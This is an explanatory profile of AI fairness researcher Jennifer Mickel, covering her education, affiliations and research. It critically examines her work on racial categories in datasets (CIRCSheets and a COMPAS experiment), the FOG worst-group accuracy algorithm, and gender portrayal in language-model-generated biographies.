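# Jennifer Mickel: career and research on evaluating AI's social impacts

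## From UT Austin to EleutherAI

Jennifer Mickel studies how AI language models portray different groups of people, which groups they serve badly, and how to test for these social biases. Mickel graduated from the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) in 2024 with degrees in computer science and mathematics. Since late 2025, Mickel's papers have listed an affiliation with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research institute. Mickel wrote some of the work alone or with two or three colleagues, mostly on race, gender and accuracy across groups. The rest comes from large collaborations, one with more than forty authors, on how AI developers test their systems and what they publish about the results.

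### Some terms

An evaluation systematically tests how an AI model behaves and usually produces a score or a documented finding. Many evaluations measure ability, such as skill at mathematics or coding, while social impact evaluations examine effects on people and society, including bias, loss of privacy, environmental harm, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) defines social impact broadly, as any immediate or long-term effect a system has on people and their communities. It focuses mainly on marginalization and harm that researchers can evaluate.

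A base system is a generative AI model and its components, such as its training data, considered before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. Researchers can measure some of its properties at that stage, such as the electricity used in training, but can measure others only in part. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the example of bias in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* A researcher can measure skewed associations in a base model's output, but needs evidence about society to link them to systemic discrimination.

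Representational harm comes from how a social group is portrayed, or from leaving it out. Early research on fairness in machine learning dealt mostly with allocational harm, in which a system unfairly denies people a job, a loan or a home. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of image tagging, explains why that emphasis fits some systems poorly. Software that tags images or produces text seldom allocates opportunities, but it can change what people believe about a group and so affect the group's standing. One of the paper's examples is a search engine that returns more pictures of men than of women for the query "doctor".

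Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages such as those of race and gender combine, so studying each alone misses some harms. A model might look acceptable in tests on women as a whole and on Black people as a whole, yet perform poorly for Black women. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language technology research about LGBTQIA+ people, which Mickel co-wrote with 18 others, describes intersectionality as a framework for understanding how intersecting systems of power reinforce inequality. It reports that few of the surveyed papers put the framework into practice.

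### Education and undergraduate research

At UT Austin, Mickel belonged to Turing Scholars, an honors program for computer science students, and Polymathic Scholars, an honors program in which science students design their own interdisciplinary field of study. Mickel minored in African and African diaspora studies, sociology, and women and gender studies. *Celebrating the 2024 College of Natural Sciences Dean’s Honored Graduates* (Robards-Forbes, 2024) lists Mickel among that year's recipients of the title, the college's highest honor for students. Faculty members nominate candidates for research, academic work, community building and service. Mickel's service included being co-president of the Turing Scholars Student Association and leading a diversity initiative at the student group ACM for Change, which tried to improve the experience of underrepresented groups in computer science.

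Mickel's research draws directly on the minors. Robards-Forbes described Mickel as a student who used "sociological insights" to find biases in AI systems, develop fairer algorithms and set out choices that developers should make with intersectionality in mind. Mickel wrote an honors thesis for each program, one on intersectionality in AI development and one on improving a model's accuracy for the group where it is lowest.

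According to UT Austin's *Undergraduate Researchers Help Unlock Lessons of Machine Learning and AI* (2024), a profile of four student researchers, Mickel's interest in AI fairness was inspired by "Coded Bias", a Netflix documentary about racial bias in facial recognition. Mickel told the university that data reflect the biases of the society they come from, and that much internet data represents a Western point of view. There is less data from "people who are not in the West", Mickel said, so the models reproduce the ideas of those whose data went into them.

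This was a short remark in a campus news story, without figures. But other research suggests that the problem extends beyond training data to the tests themselves. Solaiman and colleagues observed that developers may evaluate a multilingual system only in English, and that work on bias has centered on the protected classes in United States and United Nations guidelines. They suggested that caste may also belong on the list for a system built on South Asian data. Weber and colleagues later measured the language gap in their own field. Of the 86 papers they surveyed, 76.7% dealt with English and 17.4% with German, the next most common language.

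All the research described on UT Austin's pages dates from Mickel's undergraduate years. Mickel worked with Maria De-Arteaga, then at the university, and Sina Fazelpour on how people who build datasets should take diversity into account. Mickel and Kevin Tian, a computer scientist at UT Austin, worked on algorithms that help poorly served groups when the data contain no demographic labels, as is common for privacy reasons. Mickel also wrote a solo paper on racial categories in AI datasets and published it in 2024 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for such work.

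In May 2024, according to Robards-Forbes, Mickel intended to go to graduate school and continue research in AI fairness. No public record of a later enrollment has been found. Mickel's papers still give a UT Austin email address, which could suggest graduate study there, but this is weak evidence because a March 2025 paper gives the same address beside "Independent Researcher".

### The route into social impact evaluation

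Fairness research like Mickel's at UT Austin usually starts from one dataset or one algorithm. Social impact evaluation is much broader, and Mickel seems to have come to it through Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Robards-Forbes reported that Mickel had worked with the company "to understand the social impact of existing evaluations for generative AI".

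The publication record fits that account and narrows down the date. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Zeerak Talat, then an independent researcher, led the framework for social impact evaluation released in June 2023. They had convened 30 experts for two workshops and let the participants choose whether to become authors. That version lists 18 authors, and Mickel is not one of them. Solaiman and colleagues promised to examine the gaps in existing evaluations more closely in an update. The 2024 version has 31 authors, and the research page of Mickel's personal site lists it among Mickel's papers.

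Mickel probably joined during the revision, and the work with Hugging Face was probably part of it, though neither UT Austin nor Mickel says so explicitly. The dates show that Mickel did not help draw up the original framework, because its seven categories of impact for base systems were already in the 2023 text.

The EvalEval Coalition, a research group on the quality of AI evaluations, lists Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI as its hosts. Its study *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines how developers report social impacts. Solaiman, Talat (by then at Edinburgh) and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who had all worked on the 2023 framework, advised the study. Its lead authors were Anka Reuel of Stanford University, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Jenny Chim of Queen Mary University of London. Mickel is one of six "top contributors", the tier below the leads.

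### Affiliations after graduation

Mickel's first known job after university was at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. In an undated text on a personal site, Mickel describes building tools there that let businesses observe what a large language model is doing once it is running inside a product. Mickel was also continuing research with Fazelpour and with three thesis advisors, De-Arteaga, Tian and Leqi Liu, and names Saloni Modi and Jonathan Li as further collaborators. The text is in the present tense, but Mickel had "just finished" the degree when writing it, so it doesn't show where Mickel works now.

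Mickel and the three advisors co-wrote *More of the Same* (2025), a study of gender in text that language models generate. The first version, posted on March 1, 2025, lists Mickel as an "Independent Researcher" and the other three at UT Austin. People who do research outside their jobs often use that label, so Mickel may also have had a job elsewhere. By the time the four prepared their slides for NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, Mickel was affiliated with EleutherAI and De-Arteaga had moved to the business school ESADE.

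The 2026 papers are consistent with the slides. Weber and colleagues list Mickel's affiliation as EleutherAI in a February paper. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, February 2026), a study of tests that no longer separate strong models, gives Mickel the same affiliation as Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director. The most recent paper, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), is about a common format for publishing evaluation results and lists Mickel, one of its 47 authors, at EleutherAI.

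EleutherAI's unusual history affects how much readers should infer from those bylines. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the group chat service Discord, for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The group released a large collection of training text called the Pile, then a series of open models. One of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was for a time in 2022 the largest open-source language model. The group incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023 and turned increasingly to studying models. Its Evaluation Harness, a program that runs standard tests on language models, is widely used. EleutherAI says it has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and that its Discord server "does not strongly differentiate" between these groups.

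An EleutherAI byline therefore does not necessarily mean a job there. Mickel is not on EleutherAI's *Staff* page, but the page is not conclusive, as it names 13 people and the institute counts 15. Conversely, Pawan Ammanamanchi is on the staff page but appears as an independent researcher in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. The documents support an affiliation between Mickel and EleutherAI from late 2025 to at least June 2026, most visibly through the EvalEval Coalition. There is no public record of whether the role is paid or whether Mickel's job at Datadog continued alongside it.

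### What Mickel says the research is for

On the *research* page, Mickel says that intersectionality, transnational feminism "and other critical theories" guide the work. Transnational feminism is a body of scholarship on how gender inequality differs across countries and how colonial history and the world economy shape it. The remark about Western data helps explain why it appears in a computer science research statement. A fairness test designed around American categories can work poorly in a country where people use different ones, and Mickel had already argued in the first honors thesis that existing methods rely too heavily on the US context.

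Mickel's stated aims are to understand societal biases in large language models and in multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and to develop algorithms, frameworks and evaluations that reduce those biases. The first aim includes studying how the biases appear when people use a model for a specific task and how they affect users. In the introduction to the personal site, Mickel describes the goal as systems that "empower people without perpetuating societal harms".

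The statement is about harms from systems that already exist. Mickel does not discuss there the possibility that far more capable AI could escape human control or threaten human survival, and it would be a mistake to infer Mickel's view from those of collaborators. Solaiman and colleagues placed existential risk outside the scope of their framework in June 2023, before Mickel became an author. EleutherAI runs a research program on deception and other dangerous behavior in models, but none of the papers described here connects Mickel with it.

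## Racial categories and groups that models fail

Many fairness tests compare how well a model works for different racial groups, so someone must first decide what the groups are and who belongs to each. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, a solo paper for the ACM fairness conference (FAccT), Mickel (2024) argued that people who build datasets and models rarely explain either decision.

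### How racial categories go wrong

The argument depends on racialization, the social process of placing people in racial categories. Skin color plays a large part in the United States. In Latin America, hair texture and facial structure also matter, so two people with similar skin can be placed in different categories. People may also describe themselves differently from how others see them. In the Dominican Republic, "Black" is a word for Haitians, which helps explain why some Dominicans whom Americans would see as Black do not select that label on the US census.

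Mickel's main example is the category "Black" in three countries. In Australia it refers to Aboriginal peoples, who would not count as Black in the United States. In South Africa, people of mixed African ancestry are "coloured", while Americans would usually call them Black. If developers built a dataset for all three countries using the Australian meaning and did not document it, an American team could test a model on the "Black" rows, get a good score and conclude that the model works for African Americans, even though the data contain none.

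A racial category can also hide a group within a single country. US practice was to count people of Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) descent as white, although many do not see themselves that way and their experiences differ from those of people with European ancestry. If a model works badly for them, an audit by race will not show it, because their results are averaged with those of everyone else counted as white.

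That example was already changing when Mickel posted the paper in April 2024. *Disaggregation Nation 2024 MidYear Update* (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2024) reports that on March 28, revised federal standards added a MENA category and merged the separate questions on race and ethnicity. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026) estimates that the group had between 3.1 and 5.2 million people in 2024, depending on the method of counting. The categories may change again, since *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026) describes a proposal to stop asking about race in the census altogether. A column headed "White" can therefore mean different things depending on the date of the data.

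Mickel cites evidence from computer vision that this happens in real datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), Khan and Fu found that face datasets with similar racial labels applied them inconsistently, even when the datasets came from similar cultures. They also warned that a dataset with equal numbers in each racial category can still leave out whole ethnic groups, or people who don't fit the stereotype of their category.

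### The COMPAS experiment

Mickel used data about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, to test the effect of group composition. The data come from Broward County, Florida, and became a standard test case after journalists at ProPublica reported that the tool's scores differed by race. Mickel trained six versions of a simple statistical model (logistic regression), each on a different mix of groups and without race as an input. A "non-white" category, for instance, might contain only Hispanic defendants, or Hispanic defendants and those labeled "Other".

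The table gives three of the results. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the model wrongly predicted would reoffend.

| Groups in the training data | Accuracy, all defendants | Accuracy, Hispanic defendants | False positive rate, African American defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 67.8% | 61.8% | 39.7% |
| Black and white | 67.9% | 62.7% | 41.0% |
| White, Hispanic and Other | 68.0% | 62.7% | 35.1% |
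| White and Hispanic | 67.7% | 62.7% | 34.8% |
| Black, Hispanic and Other | 67.4% | 64.7% | 41.3% |
| Black and Hispanic | 67.4% | 64.7% | 41.6% |

Overall accuracy varies little, while results for particular groups vary more, though some of that variation involves very few people. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 102 Hispanic defendants, in which the highest and lowest accuracy for that group would differ by only three people. The African American figures are more reliable, as they are consistent with a group of 305 people who did not reoffend, of whom the models wrongly flagged between 106 and 127.

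The experiment shows that changing who is in the training data can change a model's errors for a group even when its average stays the same, which is a narrower claim than the paper makes. Mickel did not relabel anyone, so the results don't show what happens when two datasets define "Black" or "Hispanic" differently. For that part of the argument, the paper relies on the sociology and on Khan and Fu's work.

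### CIRCSheets

As a remedy, Mickel proposes a form called CIRCSheets, which has 25 questions in five parts. Developers are meant to complete it while choosing categories for a dataset or deciding how a model will represent race. People who inherit a dataset can also fill one in, using whatever records survive.

The first part contains questions about which categories the developers used, why they used them, and whom those categories might hide. The second covers racialization: who decided each person's category, and whether they asked about physical features or cultural background. The third covers the culture the dataset was made for and what could go wrong if it is used elsewhere. The fourth covers people who belong to more than one race, and groups such as Latinx people, who share an ethnicity but may be of any race. The last covers the developers' and annotators' backgrounds and which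 community members they consulted.

The following example sheet is shortened to one question per part. It describes an imaginary set of voice recordings from Sydney clinics, meant for testing medical dictation software.

| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | What are the categories, and why these? | Black, white, Asian, Other. We wanted to compare error rates for Aboriginal patients with those for other patients. |
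| Racialization | Who decides a person's category? | The patient. Clinic staff filled in the blanks for 8% of patients. |
| Cultural context | Where could the labels mislead? | In the US and South Africa, where "Black" refers to other people. |
| Multiracial people | Can a person choose more than one category? | No. A patient with one Aboriginal and one Chinese parent had to pick. |
| Knowledge | Who chose the categories, and whom did they consult? | Four engineers who grew up in Sydney, with advice from one Aboriginal health service. |

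An American developer who read this sheet would know not to use the "Black" recordings as evidence about African American speakers. The developer would also see that a Sudanese immigrant in Sydney might reasonably choose either "Black" or "Other", a problem the sheet doesn't solve.

Mickel's worked example is a sheet for COMPAS, and many of its answers are "unclear" or "unknown". The county did not explain how it assigned race, whether defendants chose their own category, or how it classified people of more than one race. The dataset treats "Hispanic" as a race, so a Black Hispanic defendant could be in either category. It also has no category for Pacific Islanders. Knowing about these gaps helps someone decide whether to base a racial audit on the data, but Mickel could not fill them years later, which is a good reason to complete the sheet early.

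None of the 25 questions covers when the labels were collected or which version of a national standard they followed, an odd omission given how often official categories change. A developer could add questions about both under cultural context.

### Would the documentation help?

The problem that Mickel describes was common in the field's early research. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers from the 2018 to 2020 FAccT conferences. Twenty-four used specific racial categories, with 14 different schemes among them, and only nine of the 24 gave any reason for their choice. Of the three that said how they classified multiracial people, one labelled them "mixed", another put them under "other", and the third left them out.

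Mickel cites a study by Abdu and colleagues for the claim that schemes with more than two races tend to reflect the US census. Abdu and colleagues are more cautious, finding that categories often reflected legal frameworks but that no paper used the exact census scheme. They gave equal weight to computer science practices, such as using algorithms that accept only two groups and preferring large samples. This matters for CIRCSheets because a developer whose algorithm requires two groups can explain that on the form and still use two.

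Documentation could still make some abuses harder. Abdu and colleagues warned that a developer can hide discrimination by choosing categories that happen to show equal results. A sheet written before testing would reveal any later change of categories, but one written afterwards would mostly record the developer's own account of the choice, which the framework doesn't require anyone to check.

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) had made the more fundamental criticism that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed personal attribute, like height, when it is a product of institutions and of relations between groups. Their evidence included COMPAS, for which one of the ProPublica journalists told them he did not know how Broward County had classified defendants by race. A sociologist also told them that one person's recorded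 race can change within a single jurisdiction. They wanted researchers to ask who is classifying people and for what purpose.

CIRCSheets turns those questions into a practical form, which is probably its main contribution. It addresses less of the criticism about institutions. Even a sheet for COMPAS filled out completely and honestly would not change the policing that produced the records or the decision to score defendants at all.

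Mickel saw prompting developers to think as a primary benefit of the form, and acknowledged that it would lose much of its value if they treated it as one more checklist. There is no direct evidence yet that the form prompts this thinking. Mickel checked the framework by talking with scholars of Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology. Those conversations were a reasonable way to find missing questions, but they can't show whether developers who complete a sheet choose better categories.

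Time is another obstacle. Datasheets for Datasets, a well-known general form, already has more than fifty questions, and CIRCSheets would add 25 about race alone. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) judged that detailed documentation does not scale when resources are limited, and proposed a much shorter "data brief".

CIRCSheets show little sign of adoption so far. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) cites Mickel's paper among more than 250 references, but this does not show that anyone has used the form. The only public CIRCSheet found is Mickel's own for COMPAS. Developers may have used the questions privately, and adoption would rise quickly if a conference or journal required the form.

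### FOG and worst-group accuracy

CIRCSheets is for data with racial labels. Many datasets have none, because of legal limits, cost or poor records. For these, Mickel's 2024 Turing Scholars thesis introduced FOG, an algorithm that is meant to find groups a model performs poorly for and improve their results.

The problem starts with the usual way of training a model, empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, larger for worse predictions. ERM looks for the model settings θ that make the average penalty over all n training examples as small as possible:

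minimize over θ: (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information about example i and yᵢ is the correct answer. Every example counts equally, so a large group has far more influence than a small one. Suppose a model is right for 98% of a group of 900 people and 60% of a group of 100. Its overall accuracy is (882 + 60) / 1,000 = 94.2%, but its worst-group accuracy, which here is its accuracy for the smaller group, is 60%.

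Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes the target. It computes the average loss separately for each group g, which has n_g members, and minimizes the largest of those averages:

minimize over θ: max over g of [(1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over members of g]

Bai (2025) describes this as a special case of a broader method, which prepares a model for the worst of many possible data distributions. Group DRO considers a finite list of distributions, such as one per group. A second model might be right for 94% of the large group and 85% of the small one. Its overall accuracy would be lower, at 93.1%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 25 points higher. Although training uses losses rather than accuracy, ERM would tend to favor the first model and group DRO the second.

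Models also perform worse on small groups when they learn a misleading shortcut. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) gives the example of pictures in which dogs often wear collars and cats usually do not. A model may learn to look for the collar and then fail on cats that wear one. More recently, Zhang's thesis *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (December 2025) reports that empirical risk minimization (ERM) often leads to severe drops in performance on underrepresented groups.

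Group DRO needs to know who belongs to which group, and FOG tries to supply that information:

1. Train a model with ERM.
2. Use the model's features, the internal numbers it computes for each example, to identify groups in the data.
3. Train a new model with group DRO on those groups.
4. Repeat if the worst group's results are still too poor.

Mickel told UT Austin that developers would "keep doing that until the worst-performing group was performing as they had hoped."

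Mickel compared FOG with Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method that also works without group labels during training. JTT trains an ordinary model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. This method is simple, but it sorts examples only by whether the first model got them right. FOG groups examples by their features, so a group can include both examples the model got right and ones it got wrong. It also allows groups to overlap, which matters for intersectionality.

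According to the thesis abstract, FOG improved results for the worst-performing group compared with ERM and with other methods that need no group labels, including JTT. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement or name the datasets. Earlier researchers had clustered a model's features and applied group DRO to the clusters, so FOG's distinctive parts seem to be the repeated cycle and the treatment of overlapping groups.

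Its main weakness is that the groups it finds may not be the ones that matter. Suppose the algorithm divides the same 1,000 people into two groups of 500, each containing 50 members of the badly served minority. Each group then has 441 + 30 = 471 correct answers, or 94.2%. Because the two groups have the same accuracy, group DRO would not prioritize the minority. A developer could not detect the mistake without some real group labels.

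Choosing among versions of such an algorithm also takes a lot of computation. The 2023 study with the dog collars found that checking the quality of the inferred groups directly could cut the computation for this step by a factor of about 100. But this check needs a standard for a good group, which is hard to set when nobody knows the true groups.

### Naming groups or finding them

Mickel's first honors thesis, written for Polymathic Scholars in 2023, took the opposite approach to FOG. Mickel argued that fairness definitions, which typically compare two groups, miss people whose disadvantages combine. The thesis proposed a database of intersectional identities that would list the cultures in which each identity is relevant and the kinds of AI system that might affect people with that identity. Developers could use the database to decide which groups to test a model on before releasing it.

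Mickel does not appear to have built the database, and it would be hard to maintain. The revised US standards have seven racial and ethnic categories, according to KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data*. Combining those with three gender categories, five age bands and disability status gives 210 groups for one country. A test on 1,000 people would average fewer than five per group, too few to measure accuracy. Someone would also have to update the entries as categories changed.

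FOG avoids that work by using an algorithm to find groups in the data, but this brings back the problem that CIRCSheets was meant to solve. A group found this way has no name, history or stated reason for putting its members together. If the model performs poorly for them, a developer may be able to retrain the model without learning who they are.

Researchers had already debated a similar idea. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argued that systems reinforce racial categories by using them but tend to reproduce racial inequality if they ignore race. They proposed having an algorithm find "race-like" categories from patterns such as residential segregation. Hanna and colleagues called it a "grave error" to replace race with such categories. They argued that a substitute can miss how race affects the way institutions treat people, and that readers will probably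 interpret it as race anyway.

This objection applies less to FOG because its groups are a training aid and are not meant to represent race. FOG also differs from software that guesses each person's race. *Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, notes that critics of that practice point to inaccurate guesses and flaws in the categories. The objection becomes stronger if a developer uses FOG's groups as proof of fairness, because good results for every inferred group would not show that a model works for Black women or for people of MENA descent.

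A developer could combine the two methods by training a model with FOG on unlabeled data, then testing it on a smaller set of volunteers who had described their own race and gender, with a CIRCSheet explaining the categories. The test would show whether FOG had missed any group identifiable from the volunteers' categories. Mickel's published work does not include such a test.

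## Gender in text that AI models generate

CIRCSheets and FOG cover how accurately a model works for different groups. A language model can also describe those groups differently, which accuracy scores don't capture. In *More of the Same*, Mickel and colleagues asked whether models portray women differently when they portray them more often.

Suppose a model writes biographies of engineers and makes every engineer a man. Its developers retrain it until half the engineers are women, but it now describes the women as empathetic mentors and the men as technical experts. Counting the women would suggest that the retraining had worked, even though each new biography of a woman repeats the stereotype.

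### Why the prompts leave gender out

Most earlier tests put gender in the prompt or offered the model a choice between "he" and "she". Standard benchmarks also tend to examine short answers, as Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bias in Language Models*, although people increasingly use models to write long texts for particular purposes.

When a prompt asks for a woman, the tester has already chosen the character's gender, and mentioning it can lead the model to write about it. When Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a biography of a surgeon who is a woman, the result described her "breaking barriers as a woman in a male-dominated profession". When they asked only for a surgeon, one result described a woman with a "compassionate bedside manner" and never commented on her gender. The second prompt is closer to ordinary use, since most people don't specify a gender. In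 *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) raised the related concern that test prompts often signal that gender bias is the subject.

Mickel and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70b, sometimes naming a gender and sometimes not. They call the gender "specified" when the prompt names it and "associated" when they infer it from the generated text. The prompts asked for a persona or a biography of someone in one of 63 occupations. Sixty came from Winogender, an existing test of gender bias, and the team added software engineer, cook and pilot.

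### How GAS(P) works

The team's method, GAS(P), first generates the texts. To count men and women, the researchers collected 100 texts for each occupation and prompt. To compare descriptions, they kept generating until they had at least 100 texts about men and 100 about women, which took about 1,000 attempts on average. They skipped occupations in which either gender made up less than 10% of the texts, because finding enough examples would have cost too much. That left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations for each model.

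A simple program then infers gender by counting pronouns, titles such as "Mrs." and "Mr.", and the words "female" and "male". It labels a text non-binary only if neutral pronouns outnumber the others and the text contains a term such as "non-binary" or "they/them". The program was right for more than 99.6% of the validation texts, but these came from prompts that specified a gender, which probably made them easier to classify. With neutral prompts, it could assign a gender to 98.2% of Llama-3.1's texts, 94.3% of GPT-4o-mini's and 80.5% of GPT-3.5's. The researchers discarded the texts it could not classify.

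They then looked for words that distinguish texts about women from texts about men in the same occupation. Their technique, Calibrated Marked Words, compares the odds of each word in the two sets:

z = (log odds in women's texts − log odds in men's texts) / σ

Here σ is the uncertainty of the difference, which is larger for rare words. A word counts as distinctive of women if z is at least 1.96. Suppose "mentor" makes up 60 of 10,000 words about women and 30 of 10,000 about men. Then z is about 3.1, so "mentor" counts as distinctive of women. With counts of 12 and 6, the ratio is the same, but z is only about 1.4, which is below the threshold.

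The calculation also adds background word counts to stop small samples from producing extreme results. An earlier method, Marked Personas, took its background from the generated texts and often flagged ordinary words such as "the". Mickel and colleagues mixed those texts with a general collection of English and adjusted how strongly the background affects the results. They chose the mixture by testing it on texts about software engineers, aiming for lists of flagged words that contained few common words and names while "maintaining differences related to gender". This makes the lists easier to read, but it also makes their length weak evidence of how much bias there is.

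The fourth step compares the lists. Each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cosine distance measures how far apart two vectors point. The distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 2 for opposite ones. The Chamfer distance from a set of words C to a set T is the average distance from each word in C to its nearest word in T:

CH(C,T) = (1/|C|) × Σ min d(c,t), summed over the words c in C, with the minimum taken over the words t in T

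The Subset Representational Bias Score uses this distance twice. Let S be the distinctive words for one associated gender, A the words for specified women and B the words for specified men:

score = CH(S,A) − CH(S,B)

In the following invented example, S contains two words from texts about women that a neutral prompt produced.

| Word in S | Distance to nearest word in A (specified women) | Distance to nearest word in B (specified men) |
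|---|---|---|
| compassion | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| award | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The score is 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15, which is negative because the words are closer to those the model uses when someone asks for a woman. A positive score would mean they were closer to those it uses when someone asks for a man. The researchers calculate one score for associated women and another for associated men, then test whether the two differ across occupations.

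The paper's pseudocode doesn't quite match this formula. It divides the running total by the number of words after adding each word, instead of once at the end, which would give the last word almost all the weight. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, and checking the public code could confirm which version produced the results.

In the last step, the researchers examine the distinctive words and relate them to social science research on stereotypes and discrimination, because a score cannot show whether a difference is harmful.

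### How often women appeared

On average, all three models wrote about women more often than men, and more often than women's share in US labor statistics. In male-dominated occupations, GPT-3.5 often gave women a small share, while GPT-4o-mini was more likely to make them the majority. Women's share also exceeded the labor statistics in jobs that women already dominate. There was little change in some manual occupations, including technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters.

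The paper plots women's shares in bands of ten percentage points and does not list them by occupation. Readers can work out some shares from its table of standard errors, because a share's standard error depends only on the share and the number of texts. The standard error is zero in all three models for therapists, receptionists, nurses, nutritionists, hygienists, dietitians and secretaries. A zero means that either every text was about a woman or none was, and for these jobs almost certainly every text was. In GPT-4o-mini's texts, close to half of the software engineers were women.

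The researchers also appear to have calculated the table's standard errors by dividing by the number of texts, 200, instead of its square root, which makes them about 14 times too small. The correct values reach roughly 3.5 percentage points, so the paper is wrong to say that the shares are accurate to the nearest point. Errors of this size are still too small to explain the overall pattern.

Non-binary people almost never appeared. Their share was zero for every occupation in GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1, and for 35 of the 63 in GPT-4o-mini. Only 12 occupations in GPT-4o-mini exceeded 1.6%, the paper's estimate of the non-binary share of the US population. The true figures could be somewhat higher, since the program discards a text that calls someone "they" throughout without an explicit label. There were too few examples to study how the models described non-binary people, so the rest of the analysis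 covers only men and women.

### How the descriptions differed

When prompts didn't specify gender, the distinctive words for women were closer to those from prompts that specified women, in every occupation and model the team could compare. Men's scores were higher than women's throughout. The difference was statistically significant for each model, with absolute t-statistics between 11.8 and 14.3 and p-values below one in a trillion. In GPT-4o-mini's text about engineers, the distinctive words included "empowered" and "young" for women, and "startup" and "technical" for men.

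This is good evidence that the models do more than write a standard biography and pick a pronoun at random. If they did only that, the remaining differences would be accidental and would not consistently resemble those that appear when prompts specify a gender.

But part of the gap may be harmless. The researchers removed pronouns before calculating the scores but don't report removing first names or words such as "female" at that stage. Their published lists for software engineers include "Alice", "Lucas", "female" and "male". A biography of a woman will usually include a woman's name whatever the prompt, which would make the two women's lists more similar even if the rest of the text were the same. The word analysis described below shows that names don't explain the whole gap, but the size of the scores is hard to interpret until someone recalculates them without names and gendered nouns,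 which would be fairly easy because the texts are public.

The choice of occupations also matters, because the 10% rule excludes jobs for which a model wrote almost entirely about one gender. The paper illustrates its finding with doctors, but its standard errors imply that at least 93% of each model's doctors were of one gender, so doctors may not have qualified for the comparison.

The evidence on change over time is weaker. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the scores for both genders moved further from zero on average, so descriptions became closer to those from prompts that named the same gender. Scores for software engineers, cooks and chefs increased by 100%. The p-values were 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, which are below the usual threshold of 0.05 but would not be significant after a standard correction for running two tests. The eligible occupations also varied by model, so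 some of the change may come from comparing different jobs. In the March 2025 preprint, Mickel and colleagues wrote that the transition "has amplified" biases. They changed this to "may have amplified" in the final version, which fits the evidence better.

Women appeared more often in text from the newer OpenAI model, but the gap in how it described men and women did not shrink. Two models are too few to show that one change caused the other.

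### From word lists to harm

The researchers sorted the distinctive words into 1,500 clusters of similar meaning to see what they had in common. In 89.7% of the clusters, the words were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. Most clusters were bound to skew toward one gender because the researchers had already selected the words for differing by gender.

A stricter, more informative filter kept only clusters that had this imbalance and appeared in at least three occupations for every model. The main text reports 30 such clusters, while an appendix gives 86 under nearly the same description. Most were more common for women. The table separates some results from the researchers' interpretation.

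| Words in the cluster | More common for | Interpretation by Mickel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| woman, female | Women | Men are the default, so writers point out that someone is a woman |
| empathy; yoga | Women | Gender stereotypes |
| sports, basketball | Men | Gender stereotype |
| passion | Women | Emphasis on passion can count against women at work |
| inspire, inspiration | Women | Success seems to come from individual effort, which hides structural barriers |
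| diversity; advocate | Women | Women become responsible for fixing inequality |

Psychologists have documented the stereotype that women are more empathetic than men. The models repeated it for many occupations in response to prompts that did not mention gender.

For the last two rows, Mickel and colleagues draw on sociologists who criticize the "meritocracy myth", the idea that success comes mainly from individual effort. They connect this idea to neoliberalism, which they describe as the theory that free markets best advance people's well-being. On this view, stories about inspiring women who overcome every obstacle can make the obstacles seem like the women's problem, which gives employers and governments less reason to remove them.

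That is a plausible account of what such stories could do, but the study does not test it, since nobody read the biographies and then answered questions about women, work or inequality. The clusters also lose much of the context. One of GPT-3.5's surgeons was known for "tireless advocacy for patient care and safety", which has little to do with making women responsible for diversity. In the preprint, the team had grouped words into categories by hand and checked how the models used them. With automatic clustering, the researchers' expectations have less influence on the groups, but errors of context are easier to miss.

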